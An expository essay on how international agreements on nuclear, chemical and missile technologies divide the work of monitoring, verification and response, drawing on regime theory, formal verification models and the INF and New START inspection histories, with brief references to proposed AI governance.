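# Regimes and standing organisations in international agreements on risky technologies: who collects information, verifies compliance and responds

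## Regimes, organisations and the difference between them

Governments have made agreements about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, the missiles that carry them and trade in the materials used to make them. Some of these agreements consist only of rules, which each government applies to itself. Others also have a permanent body with offices, a budget and staff who visit sites and examine records. Negotiators must decide whether rules are enough or whether the parties (the states that join) must also employ people to check compliance and respond to violations. The same choice arises in current proposals for international control of artificial intelligence, many of which take the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as their model.

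Political scientists call the rules a *regime* and the body an *international organisation*. States create the organisation, which has its own legal identity, governing organs, staff and budget. Everyday usage does not distinguish the two. In a newspaper, "the nuclear non-proliferation regime" may mean a treaty, the inspectors in Vienna or the export controls of more than forty governments, and designing each of these is a quite different task.

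### The parts of a regime

The standard definition of a regime comes from the political scientist Stephen Krasner. His *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (1982) describes a regime as a set of principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures that leads the actors in one area of international relations to expect much the same of one another. Principles are beliefs about facts, causes and right conduct. Norms are general standards of behaviour, expressed as rights and obligations. Rules are specific requirements and prohibitions, and decision-making procedures are the ways in which the group makes and carries out collective choices. A regime can be unwritten and needs no staff, but it must be more lasting than a convenient truce. Robert Jervis, for example, does not count the limits that the powers observed in the Korean War, such as not bombing the other side's sanctuaries,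 because each side kept to them only while they suited its short-term interest.

The nuclear non-proliferation regime has all four parts. Its central principle is the belief that the danger of nuclear war rises with the number of states that hold nuclear weapons. Its main norm is a bargain in which states without the weapons agree not to acquire them, the five states that had exploded one before 1967 agree to negotiate towards disarmament, and everyone keeps the right to peaceful nuclear energy. One rule requires every party without nuclear weapons to accept *safeguards*, the IAEA's measures for checking that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The procedures include a conference every five years at which the parties review the treaty, and decisions by the IAEA's Board of Governors about suspected breaches.

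These parts are spread over three institutions created at different times. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, contains most of the norms. Its parties never created their own *secretariat*, a permanent staff to serve the agreement. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs fills that role instead, according to *International Organizations*, a tutorial by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit group in Washington.

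States founded the IAEA in 1957, before the treaty existed, to spread the peaceful uses of atomic energy and to make sure that its help did not serve military ends. When the treaty's negotiators later needed an inspector, they gave the job to the existing agency. NTI's *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)* lists 179 member states. The agency's membership still differs from the treaty's. Bhutan and Kiribati belong to the treaty but not to the agency, while India belongs to the agency and has never signed the treaty.

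The Nuclear Suppliers Group has neither a treaty nor a secretariat. Governments that export nuclear equipment formed it after India's 1974 nuclear test, and they agree on guidelines for what to sell and on what conditions. *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)* (Vabulas and Snidal, 2011) described a group of 46 members that held a plenary each year and smaller meetings in between as needed. Each member applies the guidelines through its own export licences.

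The NPT's obligations would still stand without the IAEA, but there would be no inspectorate to check them. If the treaty ended, the IAEA would keep its staff and laboratories but lose the legal basis for most of its inspections.

Krasner's division also helps show what a later conference can safely reopen. A regime survives changes to its rules and procedures, but a change in its principles or norms ends it or replaces it with a different one. The Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives IAEA inspectors wider access than ordinary safeguards do, changed the rules without changing the bargain. Krasner's own example was the protection of diplomats. Spies who pose as diplomats weaken that regime, but because they act in secret, they do not dispute it. Iran's government challenged the regime itself when it backed the groups that seized American diplomats.

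Some scholars in that debate doubted that regimes had any effect. Susan Strange, a contributor to the volume that Krasner introduced, argued that such arrangements are "only too easily upset" when bargaining power or national interests shift. Krasner thought this was probably the most common view among scholars of international relations. Most of the other contributors held that regimes can matter under fairly narrow conditions, chiefly when states that each pursue their own interest alone would all end up worse off. The textbook case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two rivals would both prefer mutual restraint to an arms race, yet each does better by arming, regardless of what the other does. Jervis added that regimes are rare in security matters, where a state often cares more about its lead over a rival than about its own absolute position.

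Staffing starts to matter to negotiators in a prisoner's dilemma, where a state's willingness to hold back depends on what it can find out about the other side. A shared rule alone does not provide that information.

### From no body to a body that can give orders

Many designs lie between a bare rule and a large agency. Vabulas and Snidal arranged them in a table that runs from no organisation to the European Union, but cautioned that the order is rough because formality has several dimensions.

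The most informal regimes have no organisation. The protection of diplomats developed this way, with governments expecting it of one another and each providing it in its own territory.

A step further along, officials meet repeatedly but nobody works for the group between meetings. Examples are the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI), through which states cooperate to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction and their components. The PSI grew out of an incident in December 2002, when Spanish forces, acting on American intelligence, stopped the *So San*, a North Korean ship carrying Scud missiles to Yemen, but had to let it go because they had no legal basis for seizing the cargo. President George W. Bush launched the PSI in May 2003. States join by endorsing a non-binding statement of principles, under which they are to let others search their suspect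 ships and aircraft, share information and strengthen their own laws.

The founding members called the initiative "an activity not an organization", a phrase the Arms Control Association explains in *The Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) At a Glance*. It has no secretariat or dedicated funding, and a group of experts from 21 states plans its exercises. It creates no new law. Participants use powers they already have, such as the right to stop a ship that flies no flag, and decide case by case whether to take part, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Proliferation Security Initiative*. By December 2025, 116 states had endorsed it, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Joint Statement Exercise Pacific Shield 2025* (2025), which followed an exercise in Tokyo with experts from 26 countries. Important states can also stay out of a voluntary initiative, and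 the Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)* lists China, Pakistan and South Africa among those outside this one.

It is hard to tell what the PSI has achieved. US officials credit it with a part in the 2003 seizure of centrifuge components bound for Libya. In 2008 they described five further cases, including one in which an Asian country stopped a shipment of rocket-fuel ingredients bound for Iran. But the Arms Control Association points out that interdictions tend to draw on several sources of intelligence, so officials rarely attribute a success to the initiative alone.

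The next type of body has a small permanent staff. OPANAL, the agency for the nuclear-weapon-free zone in Latin America and the Caribbean, serves 33 member states. It has a Secretary General, a council of five states that meets every two months and a general conference that meets every two years. Vabulas and Snidal mention a North Atlantic fisheries organisation that ran on nine full-time employees. States can also borrow a secretariat, as they did for the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. This set of trade rules operated for 47 years without a staff of its own before the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995.

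The IAEA is further along because its employees carry out the agreement itself as well as preparing meetings about it. It is a *standing agency*, meaning that its operational staff stay in place, so the parties need not recruit and train a team each time a question comes up. An inspectorate can also serve only two countries. Brazil and Argentina created one in 1991, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials, before either had signed the NPT.

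At the formal end of the spectrum, a body can order states to act. For weapons, the obvious example is the UN Security Council, whose resolutions under Chapter VII of the UN Charter can bind every member state. Two resolutions on North Korea in 2017 contained provisions on intercepting cargo, and a group of participants in the PSI, which has no legal powers, publicly undertook to support them. A state may well take part in arrangements at several points on the spectrum at once, and use an informal one to help carry out the orders of a formal one.

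### What an organisation adds, and why states hesitate

Abbott and Snidal (1998), in *Why States Act Through Formal International Organizations*, attributed the usefulness of formal organisations to two properties, centralisation and independence. *Centralisation* means that states run a joint activity through one lasting structure with its own administration. One laboratory can analyse samples from every country, and one corps of inspectors can apply the same method everywhere. *Independence* means that the organisation can act with some autonomy, within limits that the states set. A country that would never admit a rival's officials may admit an IAEA inspector, and third states have more reason to believe the inspector's report. In the paper's opening example, the Security Council relied on IAEA inspectors rather than American forces to find out what weapons Iraq had.

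Abbott and Snidal also saw organisations as representatives of the community of states, and said that states use them in that role to enforce commitments. A demand from such a body carries a different weight from the same demand made by one powerful government.

An organisation can be centralised but have almost no independence, as with a secretariat that only books rooms and circulates papers for a hundred states. Governments often want this arrangement because a body with the power to judge other parties could also judge them.

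Many international bodies have no secretariat. *Cooperation under Autonomy* (Vabulas and Snidal, 2020) defines an informal intergovernmental organisation by three features: high-level representatives of at least three states take part, they share explicit expectations without a treaty, and they meet repeatedly without a secretariat or headquarters. On this definition the PSI is an organisation, whatever its members call it. Members of informal organisations gain flexibility and cheaper negotiations, and they keep tight control over information. Governments that publish a list of restricted nuclear exports, for instance, may not want outsiders to see the intelligence they need to apply it. In exchange, members give up a neutral party and the capacity to run large operations. *Soft Pooling* (Abbott and Biersteker, 2024) describes the same trade-off in terms of authority. States in an informal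 body make decisions together (pooling) but do not authorise anyone else to act (delegation).

Governments tend to handle the gravest matters, such as security, through informal bodies rather than formal organisations. Of the 149 informal bodies that Vabulas and Snidal identified, 32% deal mainly with security, compared with 4% of formal organisations. Most of these informal bodies also lasted. In 2017, 130 of the 149 still existed in some form, including 36 that had acquired a treaty, a secretariat or both.

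Vabulas and Snidal acknowledge that their search may favour established bodies that leave a documentary trail, and a group that stopped after two meetings leaves very little. Survival is also weak evidence that a body restrains its members, since an undemanding club gives them few reasons to leave. A negotiator who plans to start with a club and formalise it later should probably worry most that only 11 of the 149 bodies acquired both a treaty and a secretariat, and that those took more than 20 years on average to do so.

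### Collecting information, verifying and responding

Whether an agreement needs a body depends partly on what work the body would do. Collecting information, or *monitoring*, means finding out what the parties do. The parties supply some of this information in a *declaration*, a formal statement of their relevant sites, materials or activities. *Verification* means using the information to judge whether a party keeps its commitments. Responding covers whatever follows, from requesting a correction to imposing sanctions or seizing a cargo.

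Existing arrangements split this work in quite different ways:

| Arrangement | Collecting information | Verifying | Responding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hague Code of Conduct | States announce launches in advance | No inspectorate | No penalties |
| IAEA | Inspections, records, instruments | Yes, for safeguards agreements | Demands correction; can refer the case to the UN |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Members exchange information | No inspectorate | Each member can refuse an export |
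| PSI | Members share intelligence | No inspectorate | Members stop shipments themselves |
| UN Security Council | Relies largely on others | Relies largely on others | Can order states to act |

The Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation comes closest to having only an information function. According to Asia Pacific Defence Reporter's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches*, it has 145 participants. They give advance notice of ballistic missile and space launches. Nobody judges compliance, but the notices are still useful because a state that expects a test is less likely to mistake it for an attack.

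Under the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI), states can respond without verifying compliance in the sense used here. A government that stops a ship acts on intelligence about one cargo and can do so within days. It does not need a *finding of non-compliance*, the formal decision by an agreement's organs that a party has broken its obligations. The drawback is that other states have only the intelligence services' claims to rely on.

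The IAEA, by contrast, is better equipped to verify compliance than to respond to a breach. Its inspectors check a state's records against the material present, and its Board can call on the state to correct a breach. The agency's only penalties are withdrawing its own assistance and suspending a member's privileges. According to NTI, the Board then decides whether to refer the case to the Security Council and the General Assembly. If it does, governments decide how to respond, and any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto action there, however solid the inspectors' evidence.

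## Deciding whether an agreement needs outside checking

An inspectorate costs money and brings foreigners into places a government would rather keep private, and some agreements work well without one. To decide whether an agreement needs inspectors, a designer can ask whether a party would gain by cheating, whether the injured parties would notice without help, whether inspectors could work without exposing other secrets, and whether a warning would come early enough to act on. If nobody gains by cheating, or if the injured parties would notice at once, the remaining questions hardly matter.

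### Whether anyone gains by cheating

Suppose two neighbouring countries must choose the unit in which pilots report altitude. Country A prefers feet and country B prefers metres, but both care far more about avoiding collisions. In this table of invented numbers, the first figure in each cell is A's benefit and the second is B's.

| | B uses feet | B uses metres |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses feet** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
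| **A uses metres** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Game theorists call this a *coordination problem*. The two governments may argue for years over which unit to adopt, but once they settle on feet, B has no reason to switch, because its benefit would fall from 2 to 0. They need somewhere to negotiate and a published standard, but not inspectors.

An arms limit has the structure of the prisoner's dilemma. The numbers are again invented.

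| | B keeps the limit | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the limit** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A arms** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A gets 5 instead of 3 by arming if B keeps the limit, and 1 instead of 0 if B arms. The same is true for B, so in this prisoner's dilemma both arm and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by keeping the limit. Dai (2002), drawing on earlier work by Duncan Snidal, notes in *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes* that a coordination regime needs information only about what the parties want, while a prisoner's dilemma regime also needs information about what they do.

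Many agreements contain some obligations that need outside checking and some that do not, so it makes sense to assess each obligation separately. In aviation, a common unit of altitude more or less enforces itself. A rule requiring airlines to do expensive maintenance does not, because an airline saves money by skipping the work and its passengers cannot see the difference.

### Whether the victims would notice

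Even where states gain by cheating, the victims may do the checking themselves. Dai took this idea from research on the US Congress, which seldom monitors government agencies directly and relies on aggrieved citizens to report problems. In international agreements, victims can do this with little effort if they can feel the effect of a violation and tell who caused it. An exporter can do both when a foreign customs office turns away its goods. A fishing crew sees its catch shrink but cannot tell whose boats took the fish, and nobody feels the ozone layer getting thinner.

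Noticing is not enough if the victims' own government has no wish to help them. Dai combined the two considerations to predict who monitors an agreement:

| | Victims can detect violations cheaply | Victims cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Their government wants to protect them** | Victims and their governments (trade) | The treaty's organisation (NPT, International Monetary Fund) |
| **Their government does not** | Victims and campaign groups (human rights) | Campaign groups (many environmental treaties) |

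In trade, firms discover violations and their governments file complaints, so the World Trade Organization needs no inspectors to look for illegal tariffs. Under the NPT, the potential victims are other states, which badly want to know about a secret weapons programme but feel no effect from it until someone tests a bomb. South Africa kept its nuclear work out of public view for about twenty years. Two rivals could watch each other, but Dai argued that with many parties it is more efficient to give the job to a common body, which is why governments pay the IAEA to do it.

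The lower row of the table shows why nuclear inspections may be hard to copy in other fields. Governments want protection from a neighbour's pollution but also want to spare their own industries, so they rarely pay for inspectors who would visit both countries. They also often fail to report on themselves. Dai cites an American audit of seven environmental treaties, which found that only 13 of 57 parties had filed any report in 1990. Campaigners fill part of the gap, as when Greenpeace caught Russia dumping nuclear waste in the Sea of Japan, but they choose their targets and do not check every party.

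Dai tries to explain which arrangements states adopt, but does not claim that those arrangements catch most violations. The cases are illustrations from five fields, picked for breadth. They give good reason to think that central inspection is most feasible where governments care about violations that victims cannot see. Where governments do not care, inspectors may be needed just as much, but governments are unlikely to pay for them.

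### What else inspectors would learn

A state can also monitor others without their permission, using its own satellites, sensors and intelligence, known as *national technical means*. If these are good enough, the parties can limit a weapon without admitting inspectors. Otherwise, inspectors have to visit, and they may see more than the agreement requires. Coe and Vaynman (2019) built a formal model of this problem in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*.

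The model has one state that might arm and another that monitors it. In each round, the monitoring state either offers a division of whatever the two dispute or takes a costly step, such as sanctions, an attack or an arms build-up of its own. The other state decides whether to let monitors in and whether to accept the offer. If it accepts, it then decides whether to invest in a secret arms programme, which may fail. The monitoring state next receives a signal that can miss a secret programme but never raises a false alarm. A miss is less likely if the other state has let monitors in. Coe and Vaynman found that the main results also held when both states could arm.

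Access to verify compliance may also help the monitoring state win a conflict. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also sees how the base is defended. An agreement must therefore allow enough access to make cheating unattractive (the *transparency requirement*), but not so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it learns than keep the deal (the *security requirement*).

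Suppose, using invented figures, that deterring a violation takes a 60% chance of detecting it. If the monitored state can safely allow access that gives a 75% chance, the parties can agree on any level of access that gives between 60% and 75%. If access that gives more than a 45% chance would endanger the state, no inspection scheme will satisfy both sides, and they will go on arming even though both would be better off with a deal. Coe and Vaynman argue that fear of cheating alone cannot explain why arms control is rare, because a state could dispel that fear by opening its territory but is held back by the danger of being open.

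Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq between the wars of 1991 and 2003. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, yet it kept obstructing inspectors. The security organisation that had concealed the programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, so anyone who inspected its offices and questioned its staff could learn how to reach him. Iraq had reason to fear this, since the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. But a refusal to admit inspectors is weak evidence of cheating when the site holds other secrets. Coe and Vaynman also claim that if inspections had not threatened Saddam's safety, they would have reassured Washington and prevented the 2003 war. That seems too confident, given that by their own account the United States was backing attempts to overthrow him.

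Between the two world wars, the great powers limited large warships but failed to limit armies and air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies could watch the dockyard. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, so limits on air forces required inspection, which Britain refused. Inspectors would have found how small its military stockpiles were, and France might then have stopped trusting Britain's promise to defend it.

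Spies could count ships more easily than they could measure their tonnage. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, note that two American aircraft carriers weighed close to 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000, that a Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20%, and that the United States missed most of Japan's violations. Coe and Vaynman regard small excesses in tonnage as marginal, and a treaty's designer may agree. But a treaty that depends on exact tonnage needs closer checking than one that depends on the number of ships.

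Negotiators can sometimes reduce the danger by changing the method of inspection. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and place to enforce a ban on intermediate-range missiles, but then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors at its own plants on those terms. The later American proposal confined the most intrusive inspections to one production plant, where a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing anything about the design of the others. Both governments knew that this system could miss some violations, but they judged it good enough and signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987.

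The technology also affects how much access inspectors need and how much that access reveals. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) describes technologies on two scales. *Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. It depends on physical features such as size, on how people build and deploy the technology, and on how quickly they can convert it between uses. *Integration* is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When both use it widely, an inspector checking one weapon will probably also see other weapons and trade secrets.

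| | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: few obstacles | Naval vessels: little need for close inspection, which would reveal too much |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: close inspection needed, and tolerable | Drones and cyber weapons: close inspection needed, but too revealing |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand cell the "dead zone". Nuclear technology falls outside it because inspectors visiting a nuclear plant learn little about the rest of a country's armed forces. This helps explain why so many governments tolerate IAEA inspectors.

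Vaynman and Volpe studied 24 technologies and found that states failed to reach agreements on almost all of those in the dead zone. They coded the cases themselves, and only two fall in the easiest category. One of these, space technology, left that category around 1970 as satellites took on more uses. Their list leaves out components such as microprocessors, including the chips that a limit on AI would probably have to cover. They expect most of the omitted items would fall in the dead zone, but add that states had little to gain from restricting them.

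The superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but succeeded in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) a few years later. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe say the missiles also became easier to recognise, because by the 1970s they stood in underground silos at isolated sites and no longer resembled the rockets at civilian launch centres. Both changes came within a few years of each other, so this case alone cannot show how much the satellites and the changes to the missiles each contributed to the agreement.

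### Whether there is time

Inspection can protect the parties by making cheating a bad bet, or by giving them time to stop it. Each has its own condition.

Suppose that a state would gain G by cheating, that the probability of detection is p, and that the state expects to lose L if the others detect it. On average, cheating is worth G − pL more than compliance, so the state has no reason to cheat if

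**p × L > G**

L is itself an expected value, equal to the damage a penalty would do multiplied by the chance that other governments impose it.

In an invented case, a state would gain 40 by cheating and lose 100 if penalised. If the penalty is certain to follow detection, a 50% chance of detection makes the expected loss 50, so the state complies. It would cheat if the chance of detection fell below 40%, because the expected loss would then be less than the gain. If the chance of detection is 50% but the other governments have only a 70% chance of agreeing on the penalty, the expected penalty after detection falls to 70 and the expected loss to 35. The state then cheats, even though the inspectors are as good as before.

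Coe and Vaynman's version of this condition allows for the fact that arming takes time and may fail. In simplified notation, a deal can hold if

**δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλW − k**

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in one round, W is the advantage of success, k is the cost of trying, and δ is the weight a state gives to the next round compared with this one. On the left, S is the value the deal creates by sparing both sides an arms race or a war. It is the most the other side can offer as a reward for compliance, and so the most it can withdraw. A cheater loses the reward if the programme succeeds and becomes known, or if monitors detect it first, which happens with probability τ.

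With invented values of δ = 0.99, S = 10, W = 30 and k = 1, the detection probability must be at least 37% if a programme has a 20% chance of success per round, and at least 71% if it has a 30% chance. Monitoring that is adequate for a state just starting a programme may therefore be inadequate for one that already has the scientists and factories.

To stop a violation, the parties must also act before it succeeds. *Breakout time* is how long a violator needs from starting to cheat to gaining what the agreement was meant to deny. Checking gives useful warning only if

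**detection time + decision time + response time < breakout time**

If inspectors take two months to detect a violation, governments take three to decide what to do, and their response takes four to have an effect, the whole process takes nine months. That is fast enough if the violator needs twelve months to break out, but too slow if it finds a way to do so in eight. If breakout takes only six months, no improvement in inspection will help, because decision and response alone take seven. The parties would have to decide faster, respond faster or choose limits that lengthen breakout. The IAEA applies similar reasoning when it sets timeliness goals for detection.

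Deterrence can work even when the response is slow. A government that raises an illegal tariff knows it can still face retaliation two years later. But a state that has just acquired nuclear weapons may be too dangerous to punish, so its expected loss falls sharply once it has them. In such cases, the p in the first condition should count only violations that inspectors would detect in time.

Coe and Vaynman also found an exception to the timeliness condition. If monitoring is perfect and reveals nothing militarily useful, a deal can survive even when one side could arm quickly and the other could respond only slowly. The slower side would see the cheating at once and react no later than it would have without a deal, so the deal would leave it no worse off militarily. This may hold less often in practice than in theory, because a government that trusted the deal may have let its own preparations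 lapse.

### Whether a good record proves that checking works

Treaties with inspectors and few violations could be a poor guide for designers, because states may accept strict checking mainly where they already meant to comply. Downs and colleagues made the underlying argument about enforcement, but it applies equally to inspection. They compared treaties to the programmes of school orchestras. An orchestra that loses most of its rehearsals may still make few mistakes because it has switched from Mahler to Haydn, who is easier to play, so counting only the mistakes would wrongly suggest that rehearsals are useless.

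A treaty's *depth of cooperation* is how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. As a treaty gets deeper, the benefit of cheating grows faster than the benefit of cooperating, so the penalty must grow too. In an example with two countries that start from tariffs of 100%, Downs and colleagues calculated that the threat of two periods of retaliation could sustain a 5% cut, while even permanent retaliation could not sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

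"Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?" found that many treaties were shallow, meaning they required little that states would not have done anyway. The first SALT agreement froze the number of American and Soviet land-based missile launchers roughly where it already stood, and SALT II left room for 50–70% more nuclear weapons. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before states had ratified the Montreal Protocol. In trade, enforcement grew stronger as commitments deepened. Members used sanctions only once under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, while under its successor, the World Trade Organization, retaliation goes ahead unless every member votes to stop it.

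Downs and colleagues attacked what they called the managerial school, whose leading members were the lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes. The Chayeses held that states usually keep their agreements, and that most breaches come from vague wording, a lack of money or skill, or social and economic changes beyond a government's control. Their remedy was to settle disputes, help struggling states and make every state's conduct more visible. They argued that the likelihood of being caught could deter even a deliberate violator without sanctions, because it "reduces the expected benefits rather than increasing the costs".

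This last claim is correct but incomplete. If discovery lets rivals cancel the advantage, the hypothetical gain of 40 is worth only 20 on average to a state with a 50% chance of discovery. A secret programme that cost less than 20 would still be worth trying. Some violations also look deliberate. Downs and colleagues could not see how vague wording or poverty would explain the oversized warships of the 1920s and 1930s.

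Downs and colleagues' argument is weakest on three treaties from the end of the Cold War. The INF Treaty, the treaty on conventional forces in Europe and the first strategic arms reduction treaty (START) all required real cuts, and none provided for enforcement. Downs and colleagues were reluctant to count the cuts as deep because they measured them against the behaviour of a Soviet system that had since disappeared. Yet the Soviet government signed all three treaties before it fell, and it signed the INF Treaty four years before. The INF Treaty suggests that well-designed inspection can make a demanding agreement possible, at least between two powers that can each retaliate independently.

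## Choosing who checks: the parties, an existing body or a new agency

Once negotiators decide that an agreement needs outside checking, they must choose who will do it. The parties can send their own officials to inspect one another's sites (*party-on-party inspection*). They can give the job to an existing organisation, as the NPT's negotiators did with the IAEA (*delegated inspection*). They can also create a new agency, as the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 did with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Sometimes negotiators sign a treaty without agreeing on any of these. They did so with biological weapons, and governments are still trying to fix that omission more than fifty years later.

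### What states have chosen so far

The number of parties to a treaty is a fairly good guide to who checks compliance. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, compared 99 compliance mechanisms (provisions for checking, such as a right to visit a base) in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. The mechanisms came from the arms control database of the Alva Myrdal Centre, a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University in Sweden. The parties did their own inspecting in 95% of bilateral cases. Institutional inspectors, from an existing or new organisation, appeared in 4.9% of bilateral cases and 47.4% of multilateral ones.

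Part of the difference comes from the number of pairs of parties that might want to inspect each other, which is n(n − 1)/2 for n parties. Two parties make one pair, 30 make 435, and the 193 parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention make 18,528. A common inspectorate needs only one working relationship with each party.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues produced their figures in April 2026, during a two-day research sprint in which about 60 people worked on the centre's data. Their post gives percentages without the counts. The percentages fit 18 of 38 multilateral mechanisms and 3 of 61 bilateral ones, 99 in total, so the comparison probably counts mechanisms rather than treaties. If so, a detailed agreement like the INF Treaty is counted several times, and an agreement with no mechanism is left out. The full database holds 128 agreements (Alva Myrdal Centre, 2026).

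The association is also weak evidence of cause. The best-known bilateral treaties were between Washington and Moscow, which had their own satellites and trained officers and were reluctant to let an outside body into their missile bases. They might have preferred to inspect each other even if a third country had joined. And with the multilateral figure at 47.4%, more than half of those treaties did without institutional inspectors.

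Institutional inspectors used remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of party inspectors. The IAEA has cameras and seals in nuclear plants, and the organisation preparing for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty runs a network of 337 facilities to detect nuclear explosions. But rival states also watch each other from afar, as the superpowers did with their own satellites. All ten clauses in the data that forbid interference with national technical means, such as these satellites, were in bilateral treaties, as were all seven bans on concealment. An agency has to persuade its members to pay for instruments and to let it install them.

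Weapons agreements are more likely than most others to provide for some kind of monitoring. In *Monitoring provisions*, Koremenos (2016) studied a random sample of international agreements and found that 60% provided for monitoring. The share was 89% for disarmament agreements and zero for monetary ones. She found that states are especially likely to provide for monitoring when they are very uncertain about how the others will behave.

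The share of agreements that give monitoring to an existing organisation varies even more. In Koremenos's sample, it was 63% for human rights agreements but only 10% for economic ones. The low economic figure fits Dai's account of trade. The 63% does not measure how thoroughly the organisations check compliance, and some do little more than read governments' reports on themselves.

A third study, *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026), came from the same sprint and tried to measure how intensive the checking is by scoring 31 agreements from 0 to 100. The table shows some of the scores, rounded, and who was responsible for checking.

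| Agreement | Who checks | Score |
|---|---|---|
| START I | The two parties | 59 |
| New START | The two parties | 57 |
| INF Treaty | The two parties | 54 |
| Iran nuclear deal of 2015 | The IAEA | 49 |
| Open Skies Treaty | The parties | 36 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Nobody | 19 |
| Antarctic Treaty | The parties | 17 |
| Seabed Treaty | The parties | 14 |

Wan and colleagues conclude that multilateral treaties have weaker verification than bilateral ones, even for equally dangerous weapons. They attribute this to the political symmetry between the superpowers, each of which had the motive and the means to insist on strict checks. That explanation is plausible, but the scoring method favours it. A treaty's score rises with provisions on national technical means, which seem to be almost entirely bilateral. The score also gives most weight to the number of mechanisms and the depth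 of access, and less to what the team regards as institutional architecture. A different team could reasonably have given more weight to having a neutral inspector.

The scores also reflect the treaties as written, which can differ from how they are carried out. New START has the second-highest score in the table, but nobody carried out an inspection under it in its last six years.

### Two rivals that inspect each other

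The INF Treaty of 1987 is probably the best example of what parties can achieve by inspecting each other. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 they had destroyed 2,692. Each government first gave the other a list of its missiles and their locations. Inspectors then visited the sites to check the list, watched the destruction, and returned to confirm that the bases had closed. For more than ten years, each side could also inspect listed sites at short notice, up to 20 times a year at first and 10 times a year towards the end.

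The factories needed a different arrangement. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and went on making a longer-range missile whose first stage looked much like the SS-20's. The United States therefore kept thirty inspectors living beside the plant for thirteen years to watch every truck that left the gate, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount. Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. An agency could not easily have justified keeping thirty people at one factory for that long, but the American government considered it worthwhile.

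When the two sides disagreed, they took the matter to the Special Verification Commission, which met whenever either government asked. The commission consisted only of the two delegations. It could settle a practical problem, such as how to use a piece of equipment, because both governments wanted the inspections to continue, but it could not settle an accusation that one of them denied.

This became important after the inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned missile. Russia denied it and made accusations of its own. The commission met again in 2016 and 2017 without resolving the dispute, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. America's allies accepted its evidence, but much of it was secret, and other governments had no independent report to help them judge who was right.

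New START, which took effect in 2011, limited each country to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Its checking had several layers:

- Twice a year, each government gave the other a full account of its strategic forces and where they were.
- Between those exchanges it sent notifications when, for example, it moved a missile or took one out of service. The two governments sent each other more than 25,000 of these.
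- Each side could carry out 18 inspections a year, up to ten of them at bases with deployed weapons and up to eight at other sites.
- A Bilateral Consultative Commission was to meet at least twice a year to deal with problems in private.

Under New START, inspections checked the figures that the United States and Russia declared to each other. Inspectors named the base they wanted to see only after arriving in the country. Their hosts told them how many warheads each missile there carried, and the inspectors chose one missile to check. They counted its warheads, which were covered to hide their design. One visit could not establish how many warheads Russia had, but a government that filed false figures risked inspectors choosing a missile that would reveal it. By early 2020 the two countries had carried out 328 inspections, nearly as many as the quota allowed.

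### How New START's inspections ended

News reports disagree about when the checking stopped. The Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) dates the end of inspections to 2020, when both countries suspended them because of the pandemic. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) gives 2023, when Russia refused inspections and halted the data exchanges. Both dates make sense because the checks ended in stages. No inspections took place after March 2020, and the consultative commission did not meet after 2021. In August 2022 Russia formally exempted its sites from inspection temporarily, complaining that sanctions and visa rules kept its own inspectors out of the United States. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, saying it could not admit American inspectors while the United States and its allies sought its defeat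 in Ukraine, but he promised to respect the limits on weapons.

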